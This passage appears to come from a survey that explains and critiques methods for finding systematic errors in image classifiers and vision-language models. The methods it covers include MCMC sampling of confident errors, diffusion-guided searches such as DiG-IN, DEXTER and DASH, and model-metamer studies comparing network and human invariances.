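| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

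In most rows, more than half of the apparent errors were not clear errors, because people thought the image had changed class or no longer showed anything relevant, or they disagreed with each other. The diffusion model did worst on digits and best on CIFAR-10, although each dataset's classifier was the same in every column. A tester who used only one generator could therefore misjudge how many mistakes the classifier makes.

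The search by Maryam and colleagues stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so its images lie close to a decision boundary, where people are also likely to be unsure. The confident errors that Booth and colleagues sampled may include fewer images that people find ambiguous, but confirming this would require independent human labels.

### Confident errors after domain adaptation

Booth and colleagues used sampling to compare two classifiers that had learned to read digits from SVHN's labelled photographs of house numbers and were then tested on MNIST. One had also trained on unlabelled MNIST images, using adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which raised its accuracy on MNIST from 61 to 71 per cent.

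The researchers then used an MNIST GAN to sample images on which each classifier was highly confident, and labelled ten images per class by hand. The ordinary classifier was right on 80 per cent of these images, which is above its overall accuracy. The ADDA classifier was right on 72 per cent, hardly better than its overall accuracy, so its high confidence was almost no guide to whether an answer was right. The researchers infer that ADDA made the classifier more overconfident.

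This may be true, but 100 images per classifier are too few to establish it. Even if the two classifiers were equally accurate on such images, a difference of at least eight points would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The images from one run can also be very similar. In the examples the researchers show, every image that the ADDA classifier confidently labels "1" is a 0. If the ten hand-labelled images for "1" were also all 0s, this one confusion would lower the ADDA classifier's accuracy by ten points, which is more than the whole difference between the classifiers.

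One could answer the question more easily with MNIST's 10,000 labelled test images, by selecting those that each classifier predicts with high confidence and comparing the accuracies. Sampling would still be useful for showing what the errors look like.

### What the sampler can miss

A generator with five latent numbers can vary an image in only five ways at once, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The sampler can't find an error that depends on some other kind of variation, however long it runs. Booth and colleagues say their method is limited to low-dimensional latent spaces because MCMC in high-dimensional ones remains an open problem.

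They also have no reliable way to tell when a run is long enough. They stopped after 500 samples for CLEVR, where each sample takes 3.75 seconds, and after 2,000 for the other datasets. One CLEVR target, scenes with cones that the classifier took to contain five cubes, needed 1,500 samples. The low average for two cylinders probably also reflects a run that was too short. With σ at 0.05, an image with 54.5 per cent confidence has about 10^−18 times the weight of a perfect match, so a chain that had reached the confident errors would almost never return to such an image.

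A failed search is hard to interpret. For example, the sampler found no images that the classifier confidently mistook for trousers. Perhaps the classifier never makes this mistake on images generated from the latent space, or perhaps the sampler didn't reach the region where it does. Booth and colleagues warn that people may trust a classifier too much when the method reveals no errors.

Even a successful search doesn't show how common the errors are or how much of the target set the samples cover. The sampler returns 2,000 images whether errors make up one in a hundred of the generator's images or one in a billion, because MCMC uses only the ratio between two scores and never calculates the total probability of the target set. The researchers leave estimating coverage and grouping the samples into distinct kinds of error to future work.

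### Later versions and larger generators

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, applied the same approach to robot controllers to find likely situations in which a robot behaves in a chosen way. They replaced the hand-picked σ with α, roughly the share of ordinary situations that should count as close to the target. With α at 0.1, for example, they choose σ so that a tenth of random situations fall within √3σ of the target. α means the same thing whatever the units, but if the target behaviour is rare, σ has to be larger and the samples match the target less closely.

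Zhou and colleagues also compared sampling with a simpler method, which runs many random situations and keeps the few that come closest to the target. As it ran more situations, the ones it kept became more extreme and less varied. In one case, samples from their own method showed that a controller trained on demonstrations usually went round obstacles on the left. They restarted the chain many times and got the same result, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The same check would be useful for classifier results.

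*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to produce the latent vectors, in order to work with larger latent spaces. This network turns noise into a latent vector step by step, and learns to produce each vector with a probability proportional to that vector's score. After training, it can generate samples without running a Markov chain. The paper's latent vectors range in length from a few hundred numbers to 65,536. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) extends the approach to generators whose latent code is a sequence of discrete tokens.

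On CIFAR-10, Venkatraman and colleagues compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), using the same generators and classifier. With both generators, their sampler produced more realistic images, but HMC's images had higher classifier scores. With the better generator, the log probability of the target class averaged −3.35 for their samples, a geometric mean probability of 3.5 per cent, so some samples must have missed the class almost completely. On larger images of faces, their sampler matched a written description much better than HMC did, but its images were less varied. Some of HMC's variety may have come from failing to match the description, since unrestricted faces from the same generators were at least as varied.

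Venkatraman and colleagues wanted to generate images on request rather than examine a classifier, and they weighted each image by its probability for the target class. This gives an image with 50 per cent confidence half the weight of a perfect match, whereas the narrower score, with a σ of 0.05, gives it almost none. Studying a particular confidence level with their sampler would require restoring the narrower score, which would also make the sampler harder to train.

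## Turning generated pictures into hypotheses and testing them on real photographs

Booth and colleagues suspected that a red cylinder had caused a wrong prediction, so they removed it from the scene description and rendered the picture. Photographs have no scene description to edit, so researchers who generate realistic pictures for a photograph classifier have to guess which features raised its score and then find a way to test that guess on real photographs.

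### A score for each question

Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, start from a question about a trained model, such as which inputs it assigns to a stated label. They turn the question into a guidance function G, which is low for inputs that fit the question and high for the rest. They then sample from the distribution

p(x) ∝ exp(−G(x)/τ),

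where the temperature τ sets how strict the sampling is. For a question about a label, G can be the cross-entropy loss, −log q. An input with confidence q then has the weight q^(1/τ). With τ at 0.1, an input with 90 per cent confidence gets 35 per cent of the weight of a perfect match, and one with 50 per cent confidence gets 0.1 per cent.

Booth and colleagues sample inputs at a chosen confidence, which fits the same formula if G measures the gap between the model's confidence and the target and includes a penalty for improbable inputs. Other choices of G favour inputs on which a model is uncertain, inputs whose label flips when the model's weights change slightly, or inputs for which two models give different predictions.

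To draw the samples, Kıral and colleagues use Langevin sampling, a form of MCMC that adds noise to gradient descent. Each proposed step is

x_new = x − η∇G(x) + √(2ητ) ε,

where η is the step size and ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The sampler then accepts or rejects the step, as in other forms of MCMC. Suppose there is a single input value x and G is x²/2. Gradient descent would always end at 0, but with τ at 0.1 the samples spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

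For images, the chain runs in the latent space of an autoencoder, as Booth and colleagues' sampler did with a VAE. Kıral and colleagues do this partly because many implausible images also have a low G. Apart from G, the formula gives every latent vector the same weight, even vectors unlike those of any real image, so any preference for ordinary images beyond what the autoencoder provides has to come from an extra term in G.

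### From orange pictures to recoloured goldfish

Kıral and colleagues tested the approach on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, generating some pictures that it labelled "goldfish" and others that it labelled "snail". At full size, a picture has 256 by 256 pixels and a latent code of 16,384 numbers, far more than the five that Booth and colleagues used for digits. With a code that large, the autoencoder kept small patches consistent but not the whole picture. The researchers therefore sampled a small picture first, enlarged it in stages and added a term to G that kept each stage close to the previous one.

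Every goldfish picture contained orange, and most had a dark spot like an eye. The snail pictures tended to have curved shapes like antennae. The procedure was the same for both classes, so the difference between the two sets probably comes from the classifier. But the orange could have been unimportant for classifying photographs of goldfish, just as the blue in the evolved starfish image may not matter for photographs of starfish.

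The researchers altered the colours of the 50 goldfish photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which the classifier had not trained on, and did the same for other classes. The table shows how many of the 50 photographs in each class the classifier labelled correctly.

| Change to the photographs | Goldfish | Snail | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 45 | 48 |
| Converted to greyscale | 34 | 44 | 48 |
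| Red and green swapped | 40 | 40 | 49 |
| Red and blue swapped | 31 | 42 | 48 |
| Green and blue swapped | 46 | 41 | 49 |

Removing colour reduced the classifier's correct answers by 14 on goldfish, one on snails and none on zebras. Colour therefore affects how it labels real photographs of goldfish, although it still recognised about two thirds of them in grey.

Orange consists of a lot of red, some green and little blue, so swapping green and blue, as in the last row, turns it bright pink. The classifier still labelled 46 of the photographs correctly. Kıral and colleagues infer that it relies mainly on the red channel, rather than on orange as originally guessed. The swaps also recolour the water and plants, so recolouring only the fish would be a better test.

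The greyscale result shows only that the classifier doesn't need the green of the grass to recognise zebras. They go too far in suggesting that it relies on the animal's black and white and not, for example, on green grass, because greyscale removes the green but leaves the grass's texture and position.

The generated pictures contributed less here than the photographs did. Colour is an obvious cue to test for goldfish, and anyone could convert the validation photographs of all 1,000 classes to greyscale without generating anything. The researchers show no generated pictures of cucumbers, yet converting the cucumber photographs to greyscale reduced the number of correct answers from 36 to 28. Generation would be more useful for finding a cue that nobody had thought of. The eye-like spot and the antennae are closer to being such cues, but the colour changes don't test either of them.

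### Where two credit models disagree

The same method works on tables of numbers. Kıral and colleagues trained two models to classify home-equity credit applications as good or bad risks. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Their test accuracies were 70.5 and 71.8 per cent, and the models disagreed on only 5.5 per cent of test cases. When the researchers chose a G that rewards opposite answers, the models disagreed on 90.1 per cent of the generated cases.

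The second percentage measures how well the search worked, not how often the models disagree in practice. The test set also contains real disagreements to inspect, about 115 if it held a fifth of the 10,459 applications.

Generation can add cases unlike those in the test set, but some of them may be impossible. Compared with applicants in the test data, the generated applicants tended to have opened their latest credit account longer ago, but also to have opened more accounts in the past 12 months. Someone who opened their latest account two years ago can't have opened three in the past year. The published charts show each feature separately, so we can't tell from them whether any single record contains such a contradiction. Kıral and colleagues suggest adding constraints between features in future work.

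A smaller experiment on wines shows how generated cases can lead to a firm explanation. The researchers generated 50 wines that a decision tree assigned to one region with certainty but that a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, found almost equally likely to come from any of three regions. The generated wines averaged 1,201 for proline, an amino acid, compared with 520 in real wines from the region the tree chose. The researchers followed the tree's rules and found that it had classified the generated wines by colour intensity alone. An image classifier has no such rules to follow, so researchers have to test a hypothesis about it by experiment.

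### Steering a diffusion model by a classifier's output

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion, which is a diffusion model guided by a written prompt. The model first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. If removing the noise involves no further randomness, the starting noise and these lists fully determine the image. The researchers can therefore generate an image, pass it to a classifier, and calculate how each number in the noise and the lists should change to bring the classifier's output closer to the one they want. They repeat this while keeping the weights of both networks fixed.

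Unlike prompts, the optimised lists need not correspond to any sentence, so the search can reach images that nobody would have thought to describe.

To find disagreements between two classifiers, the researchers maximise p_f(y) − p_g(y), where p_f and p_g are the classifiers' confidences in class y. One comparison pairs a ConvNeXt trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the name of each class and picking the closest.

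For the class "waffle iron", the search started with an ordinary picture generated from the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron" and ended with a picture of waffles and no iron. CLIP labelled this last picture "waffle iron", but the ConvNeXt did not. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's use of the class name, since a picture that matches one of the two words is already close to the full name. They then retrieved real pictures of waffles from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images, and found that the two classifiers disagreed on these in the same way.

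ImageNet has no class for waffles, so "waffle iron" may be the best label available to CLIP. CLIP also labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge", an error that is harder to excuse because ImageNet's list includes "viaduct", which the researchers consider correct.

### From pictures to a written account

Someone still has to look at the images and describe what they have in common. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. It starts with a phrase that contains gaps, which a language network called BERT fills with words. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the phrase, and the classifier scores the picture. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that influences BERT's choice of words, until the pictures score highly for the target class. The result is readable text, unlike the lists of numbers that *DiG-IN* optimises.

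The training signal becomes very weak as it travels back through all these networks, so the researchers also train BERT to predict the words that have worked best so far. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, an average of 75 in 100 pictures activated the target class with this addition, compared with 12 without it.

Using only the class name as the prompt succeeded for 65% of pictures. Nearly all of *DEXTER*'s advantage came from the 15 classes chosen for their spurious features, which are shortcut cues such as a typical background. *DEXTER* averaged 63% on those classes, compared with 43% for the class name, and 88% on the other 15, compared with 86%. Results varied so much between classes that the 20-point gap could be partly due to chance.

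Carnemolla and colleagues generate 50 pictures for a class, have GPT-4o mini caption each one, and have another instance of the same model write a report from the captions. They tested this method on classifiers that distinguish faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those of people aged 50 to 59. One classifier was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and another was trained on mostly men in the younger group and mostly women in the older one.

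People gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5, and a language model gave them 4.5. The reports were also very similar to reports written from the training images (average similarity 0.90). But one language model wrote both kinds of report on the same subject and in the same format, which would make them similar even if their conclusions about the bias differed. A useful baseline would be the similarity between a report on the biased classifier and one on the balanced classifier.

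The report also depends on the captions, which describe what is in the pictures, not what the classifier responds to. If Stable Diffusion usually draws dog sleds in snow, the captions will mention snow whether or not it affects the classifier. If the captions leave out a texture that matters to the classifier, the report can't include it. To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues added the main cue from each one to the prompt, and the classifier's score rose. This is evidence that the cues matter, at least in generated pictures.

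A further experiment used real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair does badly on blond men. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds similarly do badly on birds shown against an unusual background, such as a waterbird on land. The researchers used CLIP to select photographs that matched the words *DEXTER* found for each class, then retrained the classifier to do better on the groups where it performed worst.

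| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Words from captions of misclassified photographs | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Words from *DEXTER* | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

The words evidently pick out groups that matter in real photographs. But words taken from real mistakes worked about as well, so on these datasets *DEXTER*'s advantage is that it can find the words without any photographs. The paper lists the method as needing no data, but the retraining does need data.

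### A yes-or-no question as a classifier

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers as *DiG-IN*, makes the search for real photographs the main part of the method. It studies vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. These models sometimes report an object that isn't in the image, an error called object hallucination.

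A model that can write any text acts as a classifier with two classes if it is always asked "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and must answer yes or no. Its confidence in "yes" is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word. The images that receive a "yes" form the decision region for "leopard", and *DASH* searches that region for images without a leopard.

The wording of the question is part of this classifier. *DASH* used the question above to find images for a model called PaliGemma. When the researchers instead asked "Is leopard in the image?", with the relevant object's name in place of "leopard", PaliGemma answered "yes" to only about 31 per cent of them. It had trained on questions worded this second way. Over 11 wordings, the average rate of "yes" answers was 72 per cent for PaliGemma and about 80 per cent for two versions of another model, LLaVA-NeXT.

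### How DASH finds photographs

For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often accompany the object but don't contain it. A fast version of Stable Diffusion turns each description into an image. The search then adjusts the noise and the prompt's numbers, as in *DiG-IN*, to reduce the loss

L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − p_det),

where p_det is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object.

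In one example, the object was a gar, a kind of fish. PaliGemma's probability of "yes" rose from 3 to 68 per cent during the search, while the detector's confidence stayed at zero. The loss therefore fell from 3.5 to 0.4. Each image takes about 50 seconds, so 50 images for each of the 380 objects tested would take about 11 days on one processor.

*DASH* then uses each generated image as a search query, retrieving the 20 pictures most similar to it by CLIP similarity from ReLAION-5B, a revised version of LAION-5B. It keeps a picture only if the vision-language model outputs "yes" and the detector's confidence is at most 10 per cent. For every picture it keeps, it retrieves 50 more, applies the same filter, removes near duplicates and groups similar pictures into clusters. A cluster is evidence of a systematic error, because many different pictures of the same kind produce the same error.

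Augustin and colleagues compared this with a simpler version that searches for the 50 written descriptions directly and generates no images.

| Model | Pictures found from descriptions | Clusters | Pictures found from generated images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 1,892 | 221,700 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 | 3,632 | 252,000 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 | 2,001 | 133,800 | 3,229 |

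The descriptions mostly led to understandable associations, such as mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a mountain bird. The generated images also led to stranger ones. One search for "leopard" began with cracks in a rock and ended with beads, and PaliGemma then answered "yes" to real photographs of beads. It also answered "yes" to baobab trees for "sausage" and to colourful wellington boots for "apple". The closest pictures in two standard datasets, one with 1.7 million images, did not cause these errors, so a search of ordinary test data could have missed them.

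Searches with generated images found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many pictures as searches with descriptions. Part of this advantage may come from searching with a picture instead of a sentence. Searching with the 50 images as they were before optimisation would show how much the optimisation contributes.

The totals depend on how much *DASH* searched. They don't measure how often a model makes such errors on ordinary photographs, because *DASH* retrieved every picture for its similarity to a suspected or known failure. The same search found more pictures for rare objects than for common ones, which suggests that models are more prone to these errors with rare objects.

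### Detector errors and transfer to other models

The detector is used to check that the object is absent, so when it misses an object, the picture can be wrongly counted as a hallucination. Augustin and colleagues inspected ten pictures per object from those found for PaliGemma using generated images. The object was present in 5.2 per cent of them, and another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous, such as an aerial view of a building that might be a barn. Most of the mistakes involved a few objects that the detector often missed, including toy mice and painted eggs.

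This is better than the labels in POPE, an established test of object hallucination. When the researchers inspected 137 of PaliGemma's supposed hallucinations on POPE, they found the object in 25.5 per cent of the pictures and judged 22.6 per cent ambiguous.

*DASH* also tested its pictures on models that were not used in the search. The table gives the average share of these pictures that received a "yes", and the share of "yes" answers for photographs that do contain the object.

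| Model | "Yes" when *DASH* found the object absent | "Yes" when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL, 11B | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models differ only in the network that processes the image, so the choice of network affects which pictures produce an error. But the version with fewer hallucinations also recognised fewer real objects. Qwen2-VL did better on both measures, and making its language network about ten times larger hardly changed the result. A model with a low percentage may still have many errors of its own, because the search chose these pictures to fool other models.

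The researchers made a harder test, DASH-B, from pictures in which both the larger Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL wrongly reported an object. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of the 1,341 pictures. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" for about 77 per cent of them, and the openly available models not used to build the test did so for 27 to 60 per cent. Three of those models had scored about 95 per cent or more on POPE. The DASH-B scores are low partly because the researchers chose difficult pictures, so they aren't estimates of everyday error rates.

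All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. Researchers were still working on object hallucination in April 2026, when *DO-Bench* (2026) introduced another benchmark for diagnosing it.

### Fine-tuning on the pictures

Augustin and colleagues also trained PaliGemma further on pictures that *DASH* had found, with "no" as the correct answer, and on pictures that did contain the objects. They kept the DASH-B pictures out of this training. Correct "no" answers on DASH-B rose from 26.4 to 45.9 per cent.

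It is unclear whether this made PaliGemma worse at recognising objects in the other half of DASH-B, where the pictures do contain them. After training, it answered "yes" to 90.0 per cent of these pictures. The earlier figure is 86.4 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 97.7 per cent in another, so the change was either a small gain or a substantial loss. Overall accuracy rose to 68.0 per cent, from either 56.4 or 62.0 per cent.

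The choice of training pictures affected this balance. In a first attempt, PaliGemma learned to answer "no" to 77.7 per cent of pictures from clusters it had not trained on, but on standard datasets its recognition of objects that were present fell from 81.1 to 76.0 per cent. The researchers then replaced some of the pictures that contained objects with ones from a standard dataset, where the objects are often small. Recognition rose to 85.1 per cent, but the model correctly answered "no" to only 57.6 per cent of pictures from the unseen clusters. Scores for captioning and for answering general questions fell slightly.

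### How far a check on real photographs reaches

A generated picture can receive a label because of faint patterns that optimisation added. The photographs that *DASH* retrieves have not been optimised. If a generated picture of beads had received its label only because of such patterns, ordinary photographs of beads would have received a "no" and the filter would have removed them. The generator therefore influences which errors *DASH* finds, but it can't create an error in a real photograph.

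But retrieval doesn't identify the cause of an error. Augustin and colleagues note that some beads with a leopard pattern are sold as "leopard beads", which might explain PaliGemma's answer, although the photographs showed other kinds of beads. Testing that explanation would require changing the beads' pattern or colour while keeping the rest of the photograph the same. Kıral and colleagues come closer to this kind of experiment because they change only the colours of each photograph.

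The search can also miss errors because the generator never draws the relevant picture. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge in *DiG-IN* that their method can find a problem only if the diffusion model can generate it. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generate pictures of a class in unusual combinations of conditions and look for combinations that the classifier gets wrong. They note that the diffusion model may instead draw the right object in the wrong conditions, a different object, or something that no camera would record.

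To limit the effect of such failures, Metzen and colleagues use the median score for each combination. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "minivan" 90 per cent confidence on seven pictures of a minivan and zero on three pictures of something else. The average is 63 per cent, which might look like a weakness in the classifier, but the median is still 90. This works only while most of the pictures are right. If six of the ten showed something else, the median would be zero.

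Augustin and colleagues point out that even ReLAION-5B may have too few similar photographs to show that an error is systematic. This is more likely for pictures that people seldom post online, such as those from a factory's inspection camera. The search also relies on CLIP to measure similarity. If a classifier responds to a fine texture that CLIP largely ignores, the search may return pictures with the same objects but without the texture.

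If the detector also mistakes an object for a leopard, *DASH* discards the photograph as one that contains a leopard. *DASH* therefore misses the errors that the two models share, which may include some of the most convincing lookalikes.

When a search finds no matching photograph, the classifier's error on the generated picture could be an artefact or a real weakness on a rare kind of picture. Staging the scene and photographing it is one way to find out. *DiG-IN* cites earlier work in which researchers found failures in simulated scenes and then rebuilt the scenes by hand.

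## Whether people recognise inputs that a network treats as the same

PaliGemma answered "yes" to photographs of leopards and to photographs of beads, but the activations in its inner layers may still have been very different. A model metamer is an input synthesised to produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a given photograph or recording, not just the same answer. The name comes from the study of human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

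A metamer that people can't recognise is stronger evidence of a difference from human perception than a fooling image is, because matching activations is stricter than matching a label. A fooling image may get its label only because the classifier has to output one from its list, and a match in activations doesn't depend on that list.

### From noise to a matched layer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked people to identify metamers from image and speech networks. To make one, they ran a photograph or a sound clip through the network and recorded the activations A in one layer. They then started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent to reduce

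‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ stands for the layer's activations for the changing input. If the photograph's activations were (3, 4), a list with length 5, and the image's were (3, 3.5), the error would be 0.1. The search took 24,000 steps and halved the largest permitted step after every 3,000.

The match is never exact, so each metamer had to pass two checks. On three measures, its activations had to be closer to the original's than the activations of randomly chosen pairs of training examples are to each other. The network also had to give it the same label as the original.

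The results can look like noise because the search starts from noise and, as in the three-pixel case, never changes anything in the image that doesn't affect the layer's output. Feather and colleagues started from noise because it doesn't favour any kind of object. The leftover noise therefore comes from the method, but the network itself is insensitive to it.

### What people saw and heard

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, including bears, clocks and knives. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, the original or a metamer, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and the participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6 per cent of the time. About 20 people took part in each of the twelve experiments, for a total of 270.

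In the first experiment, Feather and colleagues tested five standard ImageNet networks of different designs and depths. For most networks, people could recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper, and performed near chance for the deepest layers, though the networks still classified those metamers as accurately as the originals. Five more networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result.

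People's answers for the deepest metamers also had no reliable pattern, so these pictures didn't consistently remind them of some other object. People shown fooling images had a list of labels to choose from too, but they could often guess the right one.

The speech experiments used two networks that first convert a sound into a cochleagram, a map of its energy at each frequency over time, modelled on the inner ear. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. In six experiments with 120 people in total, recognition of the metamers again fell sharply at the deep layers, where they sounded like noise. In earlier laboratory tests, people had identified about 86 per cent of the words in natural clips and 89 per cent of natural pictures, so the tasks weren't too hard.

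Feather and colleagues then tested two possible causes. The first was training with labels, since people learn mostly without them. But people could also hardly recognise the deep metamers of four image networks trained without labels, which had learned to respond similarly to different views of the same photograph. The second was that image networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. Training on pictures with altered textures reduces this tendency, but it didn't make the metamers easier to recognise.

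A network that fails this test can't be a full account of human recognition, but passing is weak evidence that it is one. A network that only copied its input from layer to layer would pass, because its only metamers would be near copies of the original.

### Adversarial training helps, but robustness doesn't explain why

People recognised metamers from adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those from ordinary image networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adversarial training also made metamers from the speech networks easier to recognise, more so when the researchers altered the cochleagram during training than when they altered the sound wave. But metamers from the deep layers of all these networks remained harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

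Across 26 image networks, resistance to adversarial changes had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable a network's metamers were, but this came mostly from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A sample of 25 can't rule out a moderate relationship, but robustness clearly doesn't account for most of the differences in recognisability.

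A comparison of two AlexNet variants supports the same point more directly. One blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other starts with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust, but the first had much more recognisable metamers. Its improvement was largest for metamers from the middle layers and small for those from the last layers.

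### Whether other networks recognise the metamers

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the deep layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks, the rate at which people recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with the rate at which other networks did.

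The researchers infer that many of the invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning they are specific to one network and not required by the task. If learning to recognise dogs required every network to ignore the same things, other networks would recognise the first network's metamers. They fail to, which is good evidence for the inference. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it combines shallow and deep layers. Metamers from shallow layers look like the original, so both people and networks recognise them, which alone would produce a strong correlation. A correlation among layers of similar depth would be more informative.

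People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Researchers can't make a metamer for a particular person the way they do for a network, because they would have to record all of the person's brain activity and compute how it depends on each pixel. A method called *MAME* instead uses feedback from human perception to explore metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances aren't inevitable in recognition, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

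The results are also relevant to how a classifier generalises. Like the two three-pixel classifiers that differed only in the weight of c, two networks can agree on new photographs and still ignore different things in other images.

### How much the search decides

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether deep layers have human-like invariances. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) trace the disagreement to how those researchers searched for inputs that a network treats as the same. Some minimised only the difference in activations. Others added a regulariser, an extra loss term that favours some images over others, to make the results look more natural.

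In the three-pixel case, c doesn't affect the hidden values, so a regulariser can determine its value. Suppose the photograph is (0.5, 0, 0) and c is 0.3 in the starting noise. A search without a regulariser leaves c at 0.3. A term that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels moves c towards 0, the value of b, which happens to restore the original photograph. A term that rewards differences from the photograph moves c to 1. All three images match the photograph's activations, but people would draw different conclusions from them about what the classifier ignores.

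Nanda and colleagues ran all three kinds of search on the same networks. The first had no regulariser. The second required the activations to stay the same when the image was slightly rotated, rescaled or recoloured, which tends to produce natural-looking images. The third rewarded distance from the target photograph, measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a network's activations. They started from noise and matched the second-last layer's activations for 100 photographs per network. The table shows how many resulting images were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise, again by LPIPS.

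| Network and dataset | Training | No regulariser | Favouring a natural look | Favouring distance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 26.6% | 0% |
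| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 82.8% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

The choice of regulariser clearly affects the results. The adversarially trained VGG16 for CIFAR-10 seems to share almost no invariances with people in one column and many in the next. With the third search, almost every network seems to share few invariances with people. Nanda and colleagues recommend searching without a regulariser when comparing networks, because the natural-looking search makes them seem closer to people than they are and the third search leaves hardly any differences to compare.

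Feather and colleagues had also tested an ordinary AlexNet with a regulariser that favours smooth images. The regulariser made the metamers more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did, and the activations tended to match less well. Both groups therefore found that a regulariser doesn't remove the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on ImageNet.

LPIPS only approximates human judgement. When people compared the images made without a regulariser, they judged 99.5 per cent of those from the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 to be closer to the photograph than to the noise, while the LPIPS figure was about 54 per cent. For the ordinary version, the figures were 5.3 and 0.4 per cent. Both measures favour the adversarially trained network, but LPIPS greatly understates how well it does. The comparison people made here is also easier than the task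 in the 2023 experiments, because an image can look more like a photograph of a dog than like static without being recognisable as a dog.

The last column of the table has weaker support than the others because no participants judged those images, and the search optimised the same kind of measure that was used to score them. The search may have found images that LPIPS rates as very different from the photograph but people would not, just as adversarial changes mislead a classifier. The paper's example pictures look nothing like their targets, but a human test would be better evidence.

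If the last column is right, adversarial training has changed where an ordinary search from noise ends up, but has not removed the unrecognisable images from a network's preimage. The robust MNIST classifiers that kept a digit's old label after people read it as a different digit also suggest that such images remain.

Nanda and colleagues say that their results are generally not sensitive to the starting point, but they give figures only for the third search, which they repeated from fainter noise. No ImageNet network then scored above 4.5 per cent, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 14.0 to 3.5 per cent. Both starting points were noise, however. When Jacobsen and colleagues started from a photograph and matched the logits of another, the result still showed the content of the first photograph, so the starting point can matter a great deal when it contains a recognisable object.

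Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Uneven sampling can't explain why a network has unrecognisable metamers, because a network with human-like invariances would have none. But it could distort a comparison between two networks if the search finds one network's unrecognisable metamers more easily than the other's.

### Metamers for several networks at once

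If many invariances are specific to one network, an image that matches a photograph's activations in several networks should be easier to recognise, because it can differ from the photograph only in ways that all of those networks ignore. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They generated images by rotating through the networks, taking ten gradient steps on each in turn, and matched activations in layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth.

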